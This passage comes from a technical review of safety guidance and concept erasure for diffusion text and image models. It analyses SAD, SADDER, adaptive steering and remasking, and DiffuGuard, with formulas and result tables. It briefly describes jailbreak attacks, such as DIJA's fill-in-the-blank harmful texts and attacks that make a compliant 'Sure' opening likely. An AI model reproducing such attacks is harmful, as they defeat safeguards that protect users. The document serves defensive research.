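$$\hat z_{\text{unsafe}} \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{q_t(z_t \mid z^{(n)})}{\sum_m q_t(z_t \mid z^{(m)})}\; z^{(n)}, \qquad q_t(z_t \mid z^{(n)}) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert z_t - a_t z^{(n)}\rVert^2}{2 b_t^2}\Big)$$

The kernel $q_t$ gives the likelihood that adding noise to example $z^{(n)}$ would produce the current latent. It falls smoothly with distance, so nearby examples count most, but distant ones still count a little.

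The exact weight is out of reach. Its numerator concerns only unsafe images, but its denominator requires comparing the current latent with every safe image in the training data, at every step. For Stable Diffusion that means billions of images. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the numerator and replace everything else with a constant $\eta$, which the operator tunes:

$$w_t \approx \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_t(z_t \mid z^{(n)})$$

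This estimate rises as the latent approaches the unsafe examples, as the exact weight does, but it ignores how close the latent is to safe images, which the exact weight takes into account. For text-to-image models, Kim and colleagues also set the weight to zero whenever it is below a threshold, which leaves many harmless images unchanged. They apply the correction only early in sampling, because a blend of unsafe images acts as noise once the sampler is working on fine detail.

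On a set of adversarial nudity prompts, the safe denoiser lowered the attack success rate of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 96.2% to 63.3%. The prompt filter SAFREE did slightly better on its own, at 60.1%. Combining the two lowered the rate to 46.9%, so the unsafe examples helped with images that the filter missed.

### Counting matching tokens

The identity holds unchanged for text, because a text denoiser's probability vectors are also averages. Yusuf and colleagues built the Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) on it. They write each unsafe text as a table with one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the token at that position and zeros elsewhere. The weighted average of these tables gives an unsafe probability vector for every position. If unsafe texts with half the total weight have "hurt" in the third position, the vector for that position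 gives "hurt" a probability of 50%.

The kernel has to change, since tokens have no distances. In masked diffusion, where each token independently survives with probability $\alpha_t$ or becomes a mask, the probability that noise would turn reference $x^{(n)}$ into the current draft $x_t$ is

$$q_t(x_t \mid x^{(n)}) = \begin{cases}\alpha_t^{\,\text{matches}}\;(1-\alpha_t)^{\,\text{masks}} & \text{if every visible token matches}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

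The sampler only has to count matching and masked positions, which takes little compute. The table shows the results for three threatening references and the draft "I will □ □", with $\alpha_t = 0.5$, before and after the sampler reveals "them" at the end.

| Reference | Kernel for "I will □ □" | Share of the weight | Kernel for "I will □ them" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will hurt you | 1/16 | 50% | 0 |
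| I will find you | 1/16 | 50% | 0 |
| You will regret this | 0 | 0% | 0 |

At first, the unsafe prediction sensibly gives "hurt" and "find" 50% each in the third position and "you" 100% in the fourth. But if the sampler writes "them" in the fourth position, every reference has a weight of zero, because none ends in "them", and the average is undefined. The sampler could then complete "I will hurt them" without any correction. Shifting a text by one position has the same effect. For example, "Well I will hurt you" doesn't match the first reference at any position.

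The Gaussian kernel measures how similar a reference is to the current sample, whereas the masked kernel only checks whether the reference matches every visible token. References that fail this check get zero weight. Those that pass all get the same weight, because their number of matches always equals the number of visible tokens. The Gaussian kernel spreads each image over its surroundings, so a thousand images can represent a region of similar images, but a thousand texts under the masked kernel represent only themselves. Uniform-state diffusion avoids the zero weights because its forward process can turn any token into any other.

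Another difficulty is that the kernel's values are very small. At $\alpha_t = 0.5$, each position contributes a factor of 0.5, whether it matches or is masked, so the kernel for a 128-token text is at most $0.5^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. In the exact weight, this factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The estimate has no denominator, so $\eta$ would have to be around $10^{39}$ to have any effect.

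At the start of generation, the draft is fully masked and compatible with every reference, so the kernel weights them all equally. The unsafe prediction is then how often each token occurs at each position in the negation set. SAD also leaves the user's prompt out of this calculation so that one negation set can serve all prompts, which makes the first unsafe prediction the same whether the user asks for a recipe or a threat.

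### Making the kernel usable

In practice, Yusuf and colleagues replace the strict kernel with a relaxed one that allows mismatches. A masked position still contributes $1-\alpha_t$, but a match contributes $\alpha_t(1-\gamma)$ and a mismatch contributes $\alpha_t\gamma$ instead of zero. The constant $\gamma$ is roughly one divided by the vocabulary size, or about 8 in a million for LLaDA.

To keep the numbers from vanishing, they then take the average factor per position. If $\tilde q_t$ is the product of all the relaxed factors and $L_n$ is the length of the reference without padding, its score is

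$$r_n = \tilde q_t(x_t \mid x^{(n)})^{1/L_n}$$

This turns $0.5^{128}$ back into 0.5. The references share the weight in proportion to their scores, and the average score $\bar r$ sets the strength of the correction.

Because the ingredients are only estimates, the subtraction can again produce negative probabilities, so SAD works with logarithms instead:

$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\;p(v)\left(\frac{p(v)}{n(v)}\right)^{\eta\,\bar r}$$

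Here $p$ is the model's prediction and $n$ is the unsafe prediction, mixed with a little uniform probability so that $n$ is never zero. This is the formula for a negative prompt, except that $n$ comes from examples and the strength varies over time.

### What the repairs cost

The new scores depend only weakly on what is in the draft. The table shows the published formula applied to LLaDA, assuming the share of visible tokens equals $\alpha_t$.

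| Visible tokens | Score if the draft copies the reference | Score if it shares no token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 25% | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Suppose a quarter of the draft is visible and copies one of 1,000 references exactly, while sharing no token with the others. The copied reference scores 19 times as high as each of the other 999, but it gets only 1.9% of the weight because there are so many others. The average score rises from 0.0302 to 0.0308. The direction and strength of the correction therefore change little, despite the exact match.

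The score is also highest at the first step, when the draft contains no information. With $\eta = 10$, the value Yusuf and colleagues used for LLaDA, the strength starts at 10. If the draft matches none of the unsafe examples, the strength falls to about 0.3 a quarter of the way through. SAD therefore steers most strongly when its unsafe prediction is least specific, so it probably works mainly by avoiding words that are common at similar positions in unsafe texts.

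Such a correction can also change the probabilities of harmless words. Take the draft "I will □ you", where the model gives "hurt" 50%, "help" 30% and "call" 20%. Suppose the unsafe prediction gives "hurt" 5% and "help" 1%, and no example in the negation set has "call" in that position. At a strength of 0.1, "hurt" falls to 26% and "call" rises to 57%, but "help" also falls, to 17%. At 0.3, "call" rises to 97%. The logarithmic formula strongly favours tokens that are absent from the negation set, so it can penalise common harmless words, which are rarely absent.

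Yusuf and colleagues say SAD aims to steer text towards "provably safe regions", but the proof covers only the exact identity. They acknowledge that the working version does not certify safety. Its relaxed kernel is no longer the probability of any real noise process, and its average score is no longer an unbiased estimate of the exact weight's numerator. They give no bound on the resulting error.

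Because the denominator is missing, the estimate can't distinguish a draft that resembles only the unsafe texts from one that resembles all kinds of text, and $\eta$ needs retuning for each model and negation set. Yusuf and colleagues suggest adding a modest set of known-safe texts, which would let the sampler estimate real odds, but they have not tested this.

Even an exact calculation would guarantee only that the model avoids the examples in the negation set. If that set were 1,000 sentences, the safe denoiser would exclude those sentences but allow every paraphrase of them. That could be enough to stop a model from reciting a particular document, but it would do little against toxicity. Inexact matching lets the method generalise to toxic text outside the set, although the theorem then no longer holds.

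### Unsafe continuations

Yusuf and colleagues tested SAD on the most toxic openings in RealToxicityPrompts, using Llama Guard 3 as the judge. MDLM generated 1,024 tokens per prompt and LLaDA Base generated 256. SAD was active only during the first quarter of the steps. The negation sets came from RealToxicityPrompts itself, the BeaverTails collection of unsafe answers, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups.

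| Negation set | MDLM: unsafe | LLaDA: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 38.4% | 19.8% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32.6% | 14.8% |
| BeaverTails | 33.4% | 16.0% |
| ToxiGen | 32.8% | 17.6% |

The best negation set removed about 15% of MDLM's unsafe outputs and 25% of LLaDA's. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 prompts, so each rate would have a standard error of about two percentage points. The reduction is consistent across six comparisons, but the differences between negation sets are mostly too small to rank them.

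RealToxicityPrompts worked best on both models, and Yusuf and colleagues attribute this to the match between its examples and the test prompts. An operator who doesn't know what users will ask can't arrange such a match, so the results for the other two sets may be more realistic. On harmless prompts, steering with RealToxicityPrompts or BeaverTails left MDLM's continuations about as similar to human ones as before, while ToxiGen made them slightly less similar.

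Defamation fell the most of any type of harm, from 8.4% to 2.0% of MDLM's outputs. The figures for each category overstate how well SAD would work in use, because they come from the best setting for that category, and an operator has to choose one setting for all of them.

In a smaller comparison on 100 prompts, MDLM produced unsafe text 42% of the time without guidance, 33% with SAD, 32% with eight-particle Feynman-Kac steering and 38% with best-of-8. The run took 15 minutes without guidance, 18 minutes with SAD, two hours with best-of-8 and 8.7 hours with Feynman-Kac steering. Speed is SAD's clearest advantage over the other two methods. SAD also appeared safer than best-of-8 here, but not in the later tests on LLaDA and Dream, which used more prompts and stronger models.

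### How many examples to use

Yusuf and colleagues also varied the size of the negation set, using different prompts and random seeds from the main test.

| Examples | MDLM: unsafe | LLaDA: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 20.8% |
| 100 | 34.8% | 18.6% |
| 500 | 33.0% | 14.6% |
| 1,000 | 31.2% | 14.6% |
| 5,000 | 32.8% | 16.2% |

They recommend 500 to 1,000 examples. They suggest that results are weaker at 5,000 because each added example dilutes the weight of the relevant ones. This is plausible because the weights are nearly uniform, but the drop is small enough to be chance. If SAD mostly uses average word frequencies, a few hundred texts would be enough to estimate them, which would explain why the gains level off so early.

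The sets may have contained many near-duplicates, since Yusuf and colleagues sampled them from existing benchmarks without checking how much the examples overlapped. 500 varied examples could work better than 5,000 repetitive ones. Enlarging the set has little effect on speed. Going from 100 to 5,000 examples changed LLaDA's speed by at most 2.3%, while switching SAD on for 64 of 256 steps reduced it by 18%.

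### Preventing memorised text

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can expose private information or copyrighted work. A negation set suits this problem well because the unwanted texts are known and, as the theorem assumes, are part of the training data.

Yusuf and colleagues trained MDLM for 630 passes over WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so that it would memorise much of the text. They gave it the first 90% of a passage and compared its continuation with the original, counting close matches as well as exact ones. The average overlap was 18.6% without SAD and 16.1% with SAD, using 1,000 training passages as the negation set and $\eta = 128$. With SAD, the continuations were about as close in meaning to the originals as before.

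A stricter test measured how many passages an attacker could recover exactly. The sampler masked part of each passage and filled it in again, and a passage counted as extractable if 10,000 attempts had at least a 50% chance of recovering it.

| Masked part | Without SAD | With SAD |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of tokens | 62.2% | 11.0% |
| Random 5% | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| Random 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Last 10% | 0% | 0% |
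| Last 5% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Last 3% | 20.4% | 1.0% |

The drop from 62.2% to 11.0% is large, but SAD gave no protection when only 3% of the tokens were missing at random. In that case the surrounding words may reveal the missing tokens, so recovering them is weaker evidence of memorisation. The two columns also use different sample sizes, 500 passages without SAD and 200 with it.

It is unclear whether SAD specifically suppressed the passages in its negation set. Yusuf and colleagues drew both that set and the passages for the overlap test at random from the training data, so most of the tested passages were probably not in the set. Any method that disturbs the model's most confident predictions would make exact recovery less likely. Repeating the test with a negation set of unrelated text, and reporting separate results for passages inside and outside the original set, would show how much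 of the effect comes from the examples.

### SADDER: correcting only some positions

The image version uses a threshold to leave harmless samples unchanged, but SAD corrects every masked position while it is active. A partly different team led by the same first author proposed SADDER in October 2026. SADDER applies the correction only at positions where its gate is open.

Let $\mu_h$ and $\mu_s$ be the average hidden states for harmful and safe answers at one layer, and $h_\ell$ the hidden state at position $\ell$ of the current draft. Yusuf and colleagues open the gate when the following score is positive, which means that the hidden state is closer to the harmful average:

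$$s_\ell = \Big\langle h_\ell - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_h + \mu_s),\; \mu_h - \mu_s \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

Subtracting the midpoint makes the score negative for hidden states closer to the safe average, which keeps the gate closed. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (3, 1) and a safe average of (1, 1). A hidden state of (1.8, 1) is closer to the safe average and scores −0.4. Without subtracting the midpoint, it would score +3.6. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking* uses a similar direction without centring it, so it needs a chosen threshold instead.

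The hidden states come from the same run of the model as the prediction, so SADDER needs no extra runs. But the averages come from complete answers, while the gate is applied to drafts that are still mostly masks, so a boundary that separates finished texts well may be in the wrong place for these drafts.

### What SADDER's theorem requires

The safe denoiser identity uses one weight for the whole text, so it fails when only some positions are corrected. Yusuf and colleagues prove a replacement that assumes an oracle for rating how unsafe each position of a finished text is. Each position then has a target distribution for which the corrected prediction is exact under two conditions. The correction strength must equal the odds that the position will turn out unsafe, and the unsafe prediction must use the oracle's ratings.

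SADDER would meet either condition only by chance. Its gate is either open or closed at each position, and guidance has the same strength at every open position. This would be exact only if all open positions had the same odds of being unsafe and all closed positions had zero odds. Yusuf and colleagues present the gate as a substitute for the true odds, without a formal guarantee.

Even with a perfect oracle, targets for single positions may not combine into one sensible target for whole texts. Suppose "shoot people", "shoot pictures", "draw people" and "draw pictures" are equally likely, and the oracle marks only the word "people" in "shoot people" as unsafe. The first position then needs no correction, so "shoot" keeps its probability of 50%. But removing the whole phrase would leave three phrases, only one of which starts with "shoot", so its probability should be 33%. If the oracle marks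 both words, the target for the first position is also 33%.

A second theorem gives the general condition. Among texts that are safe at a given position, the choice of token there must be uncorrelated with the safety of the other positions. Ordinary language often violates this condition, because whether a word is harmful depends on the words around it.

### Results on LLaDA and Dream

Yusuf and colleagues compared SAD and SADDER on the same Base models and prompts as best-of-N and Feynman-Kac steering. The rate for unmodified LLaDA is much higher here than in the first SAD experiments, probably because the models generated only 32 tokens and the RealToxicityPrompts openings were limited to those Llama Guard already classified as unsafe. The negation sets contained up to 2,000 responses from the same collection as the prompts.

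The table gives the share of unsafe outputs. "Full start" means correcting every masked position for the first eight steps and using the gate for the next eight. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points with 95% intervals, between SADDER and a version that corrects the same number of randomly chosen positions. Negative values mean the gate led to fewer unsafe outputs.

| Model and prompts | Unmodified | SAD | SADDER | SADDER, full start | Gate minus random choice |
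|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, RealToxicityPrompts | 38.6% | 32.4% | 29.4% | 31.2% | −3.3 (−5.4 to −1.3) |
| LLaDA, BeaverTails | 38.6% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 24.4% | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) |
| Dream, RealToxicityPrompts | 46.8% | 33.4% | 35.9% | 34.7% | −2.7 (−5.5 to 0.1) |
| Dream, BeaverTails | 38.7% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 27.7% | +3.4 (0.8 to 5.9) |

SADDER had a lower unsafe rate than SAD only on LLaDA with RealToxicityPrompts, where the difference was 4.1 points with identical settings for both methods. SAD had the lower rate in the other three cases, although only the 11.4-point gap on Dream with BeaverTails is clearly larger than chance would explain.

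The random control tests the hidden states more directly, and the gate clearly beat it in only one of four cases. On Dream with BeaverTails, the gate did worse than choosing positions at random. The method from *Adaptive Steering and Remasking*, which relies on a similar direction, also had no effect there, leaving the unsafe rate at 38.6%. Dream's hidden states may not separate harmful from safe BeaverTails answers along the direction that both methods use. An operator could check this before using SADDER by testing whether the score separates harmful from safe answers that were left out of the averages.

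SADDER did consistently better on harmless prompts. Yusuf and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context on a scale up to 100, to measure how similar the outputs were to human continuations. SAD lowered the score by 0.7 to 1.6 points from about 84.7, and SADDER by less than 0.5. Some of this advantage comes from correcting fewer positions. On Dream, both methods used the same strength and the same steps, so SADDER applied a subset of SAD's corrections, which reduced both the side effects and the safety benefit.

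The correction strength $\eta$ carries over poorly between experiments. Yusuf and colleagues used 10 for SAD on LLaDA in the first paper and 3,000 in the second, and Dream needed 10,000. They chose the later values by unsafe rate on separate development prompts and measured quality afterwards, so a team that considered both when choosing $\eta$ might use a weaker correction.

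## When to intervene, and what to do about tokens already fixed

Late guidance can still change an image, but in standard masked diffusion, guidance can't change a token once the sampler has revealed it. A safety method for text therefore has to guide at the right steps, and it may also need a way to revise revealed tokens that turn out to be harmful. Published studies of the best time to guide measure different things, so their results only seem to conflict.

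### Early guidance and safety

The guidance window is the set of steps during which guidance is on. SAD, which steers text away from a set of unsafe examples, starts guiding at the first step and later switches off abruptly. Yusuf and colleagues chose an early window because studies of image models had found that images get worse unless guidance starts strong and then fades. In their tests on MDLM and LLaDA, guiding for about the first quarter of the steps worked best. Longer windows lowered text quality without improving safety, and windows that opened after the first quarter had little effect on quality or safety. They suggest that the early steps determine the general direction of a text, such as whether it complies with a harmful request, while later steps mostly refine the wording.

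A simpler explanation for the weak effect of late windows is that SAD's formula weakens the correction as the draft fills up. At $\eta = 10$, for a LLaDA draft that shares no tokens with the unsafe examples, the correction's strength drops from 10 at the start to about 0.01 halfway through. A late window at that setting applies almost no guidance, so the test can't show whether stronger late guidance would work.

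The memorisation tests fit this explanation. They used values of $\eta$ up to 128, and a window that lasted three quarters of the process reduced copying more than one that closed halfway. Longer windows also slow generation. On LLaDA, guiding 192 of 256 steps cut speed by 37%, about twice as much as guiding 64.

### Late guidance and quality

Rojas and colleagues recommend the opposite for classifier-free guidance in masked diffusion. They found that strong guidance while most tokens are still masked makes samples worse, and that guidance in the middle and late steps improves them.

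Their theory covers two tokens revealed in random order, with a perfect denoiser and infinitely small steps. If the guidance scale changes once, after a fraction $f$ of the process, the output is a mixture of three distributions:

$$p = f^2\,p_{\text{early}} + 2f(1-f)\,p_{\text{mixed}} + (1-f)^2\,p_{\text{late}}$$

The first term covers cases where the sampler reveals both tokens before the scale changes, and the last term covers cases where it reveals both afterwards. In the mixed cases, it draws the first token with the early scale and the second with the late scale, conditioned on the first. In a toy example with four clusters of data, the mixed distribution looked much more like the late one. Rojas and colleagues conclude that the late scale matters more and the early one should stay low.

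They then tested schedules on ImageNet images represented as tokens, measuring FID on 10,000 samples. Raising the scale during generation improved the images, and a gradual rise worked better than an abrupt switch. Lowering it consistently made the images worse.

### Why the two results are compatible

Yusuf and colleagues mainly measured how often the text was unsafe. Rojas and colleagues measured the quality of images guided towards a chosen class, and did not measure safety or test schedules on text. Early guidance can therefore make text safer while lowering its quality.

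The later experiments on SADDER, the version of SAD that corrects only some positions, show this trade-off. When Yusuf and colleagues applied plain SAD to LLaDA for only the first 8 of 32 steps, the unsafe rate on RealToxicityPrompts fell by about six percentage points, but perplexity on harmless prompts rose from 17.5 to 30.0.

Raising the guidance gradually, much like the warm-up in safe latent diffusion, would protect quality but leave the first tokens almost unguided. How much this matters depends on where the harm lies. In the earlier example, four phrases are equally likely and the unwanted prompt strongly favours "shoot people". The table shows the effect of applying negative guidance with $\lambda = 1$ to the first token the sampler reveals, the second, or both.

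| Guided token | shoot people | shoot pictures | draw people | draw pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| First only | 10% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Second only | 6.3% | 34.4% | 34.4% | 25% |
| Both | 2.5% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 40% |

Guiding only the second token is safer here than guiding only the first, because the first word is already fixed and the guidance can use it to determine whether the next word would complete the harmful phrase. It also keeps the probabilities of the harmless phrases closer to equal. The advantage disappears when a single word is harmful by itself, such as the name of a key ingredient, because the sampler may reveal it before guidance starts.

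Neither team compared rising and falling safety guidance on the same text model. Until someone does, the safest choice is probably moderate guidance that starts at the first step and lasts longer than SAD's usual window.

The guidance window also has to suit the way the model generates text. When LLaDA generates 128 tokens in four equal blocks, a window spanning the first quarter of the steps covers only the first block, and the other three get no guidance. Yusuf and colleagues avoided this in their jailbreak tests of SAD by generating all 128 tokens as one block. With several blocks, each block would need its own window.

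### How long a risky token stays risky

Some harmful tokens will get past guidance whatever the schedule. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Kim and Han measured what happens to them afterwards. They gave LLaDA harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and scored each token in the first block by how closely its hidden state matched a "harmful" direction. A token counted as risky if, when the sampler revealed it, its score exceeded a threshold for harmless text. The table shows the share of risky tokens whose scores still exceeded the threshold later.

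| Outcome of the attack | After 32 steps | After 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 80% | 72% |
| Failed | 64% | 60% |

The tokens don't change in this sampler, but their hidden states change with the surrounding text. A word like "poison" may stop looking risky when the sentence around it becomes a warning. The figures show that this happens to only a minority of risky tokens. Even in failed attacks, most risky tokens stayed risky, so their presence doesn't prove that an answer is harmful; for example, a refusal may name something harmful without explaining it.

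The harmful signal was weak at first and grew stronger as the block filled. Guidance is therefore most useful before there is much evidence of harm. Lee, Kim and Han respond by adjusting the guidance at every step and checking the first block once it is complete.

### Steering the hidden states

Their method changes the model's hidden states, which changes its token probabilities. It needs two directions, which they calculate in advance from examples in WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts.

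The gate direction $v_{\text{gate}}$ indicates whether a request is harmful. To find it, Lee, Kim and Han run the model on harmful and harmless prompts with the answer fully masked, average the hidden states at the masked positions for each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.

The steering direction $v_{\text{steer}}$ points from compliance to refusal. The method pairs each prompt with a refusal and a harmful answer, masks the same random positions in both, and subtracts the harmful answer's average hidden state from the refusal's. It repeats this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 80% of the tokens masked and averages the results, so that the direction suits drafts at different stages.

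At each step of generation, the sampler averages the hidden states of the visible answer tokens to get $\bar h_t$. At the first step it uses the masked positions, because there are no visible tokens yet. The gate is

$$g_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar h_t \cdot v_{\text{gate}} - \tau}{\delta},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where "clip" raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. If $\tau = 7$, as on LLaDA, and $\delta = 2$, the gate is closed at a score of 6, half open at 8 and fully open from 9. The sampler then changes the hidden state at every masked position $j$:

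$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + g_t\,\alpha\,r\,v_{\text{steer}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and $r$ adjusts for the usual size of the hidden states. On LLaDA, the gate uses layer 18 and the steering acts on layer 25, so one forward pass is enough for both.

The gate direction comes from masked positions in an empty answer, but after the first step the sampler compares it with visible tokens. Masked and visible positions may have different hidden states for reasons unrelated to harm, which could make the gate less accurate.

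Steering does not change tokens that are already fixed, so the method has a repair stage. After the first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses the block's average hidden state to estimate the probability that the answer is unsafe. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the sampler remasks the whole block and 80% of the user's prompt. The model then fills in all these positions again with steering, so it partly rewrites the request it is answering. The threshold on LLaDA is only 12%, so the repair can start even when the answer is probably safe by the classifier's estimate.

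### What the repair stage contributes

Lee, Kim and Han removed parts of the method one at a time and tested LLaDA with DIJA, an attack that gives the model a harmful text with blanks to fill in.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 85.5% |
| Without the classifier | 84.0% |
| Without remasking the prompt | 82.0% |
| Without steering | 73.5% |
| Full method | 63.4% |

The version without the classifier presumably never starts the repair, which would explain why it did little better than no defence. Reopening the answer while leaving the prompt intact also helped little. In this attack the prompt contains most of the harmful text, so the model probably writes much the same answer again. Most of the benefit came from removing the prompt, although steering added another ten points.

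Remasking more of the prompt lowered the attack success rate further, from 77.9% with 60% of the prompt remasked to 26.5% with all of it remasked, which removes the request from the model's input. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%, which Lee, Kim and Han take as evidence that the model can still respond to harmless requests when much of their text is masked. But a refusal rate doesn't measure whether the remaining answers still address the question. The full method left LLaDA's scores on MATH-500 nearly unchanged but lowered them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

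Checking after 25% of the process gave an attack success rate of 59.3%, compared with 76% for a check at the end. The paper labels this test as Dream, but the figures match its LLaDA results, so the label is probably wrong. Checking every block instead of only the first lowered the rate from 59.3% to 52.6%, but raised the extra computation from 19.5% to 39.4% of what undefended generation requires. Lee, Kim and Han think the improvement does not justify the added computation, but an operator facing serious attacks might disagree.

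### Damage to the text

Yusuf and colleagues compared SADDER with what appears to be an earlier version of this method. The earlier version has no adaptive gate. In the early steps, it subtracts part of each hidden state's component along a harmful direction, at both masked and prompt positions. When the text is complete, it remasks and regenerates the positions that still score as harmful, several times if necessary. The table gives results for the Base models before and after applying this earlier version.

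| Model and prompts | Unsafe | Perplexity, unsafe prompts | Perplexity, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, RealToxicityPrompts | 38.6% → 22.4% | 21 → 225 | 18 → 22 |
| LLaDA, BeaverTails | 38.6% → 15.6% | 21 → 487 | 18 → 943 |
| Dream, RealToxicityPrompts | 46.8% → 32.9% | 18 → 1,183 | 15 → 3,397 |
| Dream, BeaverTails | 38.7% → 38.6% | 13 → 18 | 15 → 27 |

Wherever the method made the output safer, it also made the continuations of unsafe prompts very hard to read. A judge model may label broken text as safe because it contains no usable harmful content. The first row shows that testing quality only on harmless prompts can miss the damage. The newer gate may avoid some of this damage by steering less when the risk is low, but these results don't cover that version.

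ILRR (Eden Avrahami and Eliya Nachmani, 2026) also uses hidden states, moving those of the draft towards those of a reference text corrupted with noise. According to Yusuf and colleagues, the method is meant to transfer properties such as sentiment or toxicity, and it takes one extra model run per step. A safe reference could in principle steer the draft towards safe text, but the operator would need a suitable one for each kind of request.

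### DiffuGuard

DiffuGuard, from Zherui Li and colleagues, adds randomness to the order in which tokens become fixed. LLaDA normally keeps its most confident predictions, so if an attack makes a compliant opening such as "Sure" very likely, the sampler tends to fix it early. Suppose "Sure" has a confidence of 0.8 and a token elsewhere has 0.6. The usual ranking always puts "Sure" first. If the sampler instead gave equal weight to each token's confidence and a separate random number between 0 and 1, the other token would come first 32% of the time, and the model could take it into account before choosing the opening.

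Randomness doesn't favour safe tokens, and it may delay a confident refusal. This could help explain why DiffuGuard raised the average success rate of JailbreakBench attacks on Dream from 18.5% to 42.2% in Lee, Kim and Han's tests.

DiffuGuard's second stage, audit and repair, checks a block for harmful content using the model's hidden states or a separate classifier. If it finds any, it removes the unsafe parts and generates replacements, with lower probabilities for harmful tokens. Without this penalty, the surrounding text may lead the model to choose the same tokens again.

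The repair can change only the positions the model filled in, or it can also change the attacker's text. Changing the attacker's text removes harmful context, but the parts of the resulting document may no longer fit together. Yusuf and colleagues found that under DIJA, the wider repair raised LLaDA's perplexity from 9 to 255 and Dream's from 11 to 537, while the narrower repair raised them to 42 and 47, respectively.

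### Reopening individual tokens

SADDER can optionally remask tokens while the text is still incomplete. At each step in its window, the sampler can remask either the visible token with the highest risk score from SADDER's gate or every visible token with a positive score. It then runs the model again, because the predictions for the other positions depend on the tokens it has removed.

The clearest test of this remasking adds it to the version of SADDER that corrects every masked position for the first eight steps. Remasking all the risky tokens lowered LLaDA's unsafe rate on RealToxicityPrompts from 31.2% to 27.2%, but increased the number of model runs from 32 to about 40. On BeaverTails, the unsafe rate barely changed, from 24.4% to 24.7%.

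Yusuf and colleagues also checked whether it matters which tokens the sampler reopens. Choosing tokens by risk score was clearly better than choosing the same number at random in only three of ten comparisons across LLaDA and Dream, all three on LLaDA. Some of the benefit of remasking may therefore come from letting the model rewrite the text, regardless of which tokens it replaces.

### Guiding models that can revise any token

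Uniform-state models can revise tokens without remasking. Schiff and colleagues therefore consider them easier to guide, and their molecule experiments support this. But the reverse step strongly favours the token already in place. The table applies the reverse-step formula to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a single step in which $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

| Denoiser's probability for the current token | Chance that it stays |
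|---|---|
| 50% | 99.998% |
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 56% |
| 0 | 33% |

If guidance cuts the denoiser's probability for a harmful word from 50% to 1%, a masked model will rarely choose that word for a blank position. But a uniform-state model that already has the word in place will almost certainly keep it for another step, even at 1%. To remove the word, guidance has to push its probability down to around one in 50,000. Stopping the word from appearing is much easier, because the chance of changing to a new token depends directly on the denoiser's probability for that token.

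Limiting guidance to a short early window is also riskier when the model can revise its tokens. A masked model keeps the safe tokens it generated under guidance, but a uniform-state model could replace them with harmful ones after guidance ends. Yusuf and colleagues therefore applied SAD to every position at every step on UDLM and Duo, and let SADDER's gate select from all positions. They reused the 300 prompts from their best-of-N test, with five random seeds.

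On UDLM, SADDER lowered the unsafe rate from 68.5% to 45.9%. Plain SAD reached 47.4% at its best setting, so most of the improvement came from the correction that both methods share. On harmless prompts, SADDER's outputs were about as similar to human text as the unguided model's (BERTScores of 80.9 and 80.8), while SAD scored 80.5.

Plain SAD was safer than SADDER on Duo at every strength tested. Its unsafe rate was 43.4% at the lowest strength and 41.1% at the highest, compared with 47.2% and 43.6% for SADDER. SADDER again stayed closer to human text at the same strength, but it didn't have a better trade-off overall. When both methods had a BERTScore of about 81.8, SAD's unsafe rate was 43.4% and SADDER's was 45.0%.

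The earlier hidden-state steering method was less consistent. Using the same layer, its unsafe rate was 35.1% on Duo but 63.5% on UDLM. Changing the layer moved that rate on Duo by up to 15.5 percentage points, compared with at most 2.2 for SADDER.

These experiments don't establish that uniform-state models are easier to make safe. SADDER removed about a third of UDLM's unsafe outputs, while SAD removed about 15% of MDLM's, but the two tests used different prompts, text lengths, windows and guidance strengths. BERTScore was measured on harmless prompts, so it could also miss broken text after unsafe prompts, as the perplexity figures for LLaDA show. A fair comparison would use masked and uniform-state models of the same size, trained on the same data, and measure safety and fluency on the same unsafe prompts.

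## Erasing concepts from the weights of a text diffusion model

Concept erasure is usually a one-off change to the model's weights, whereas guidance can be switched off by anyone who has the weights. Developers retrain or edit part of the model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, and the ordinary sampler then needs no extra computation. However, every new rule requires another change to the weights. The training target for erasure is often a guidance formula, so the model learns to predict by itself what a guided sampler would have predicted.

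### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned negative guidance into training data. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts with two copies of the image model, one frozen and one to train. If $c$ is the name of the concept to erase, such as "nudity", the trained copy learns to make the prediction

$$\hat\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(c) \leftarrow \hat\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\hat\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(c) - \hat\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(\varnothing)\big]$$

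where $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The right-hand side is classifier-free guidance with a scale of $-\eta$.

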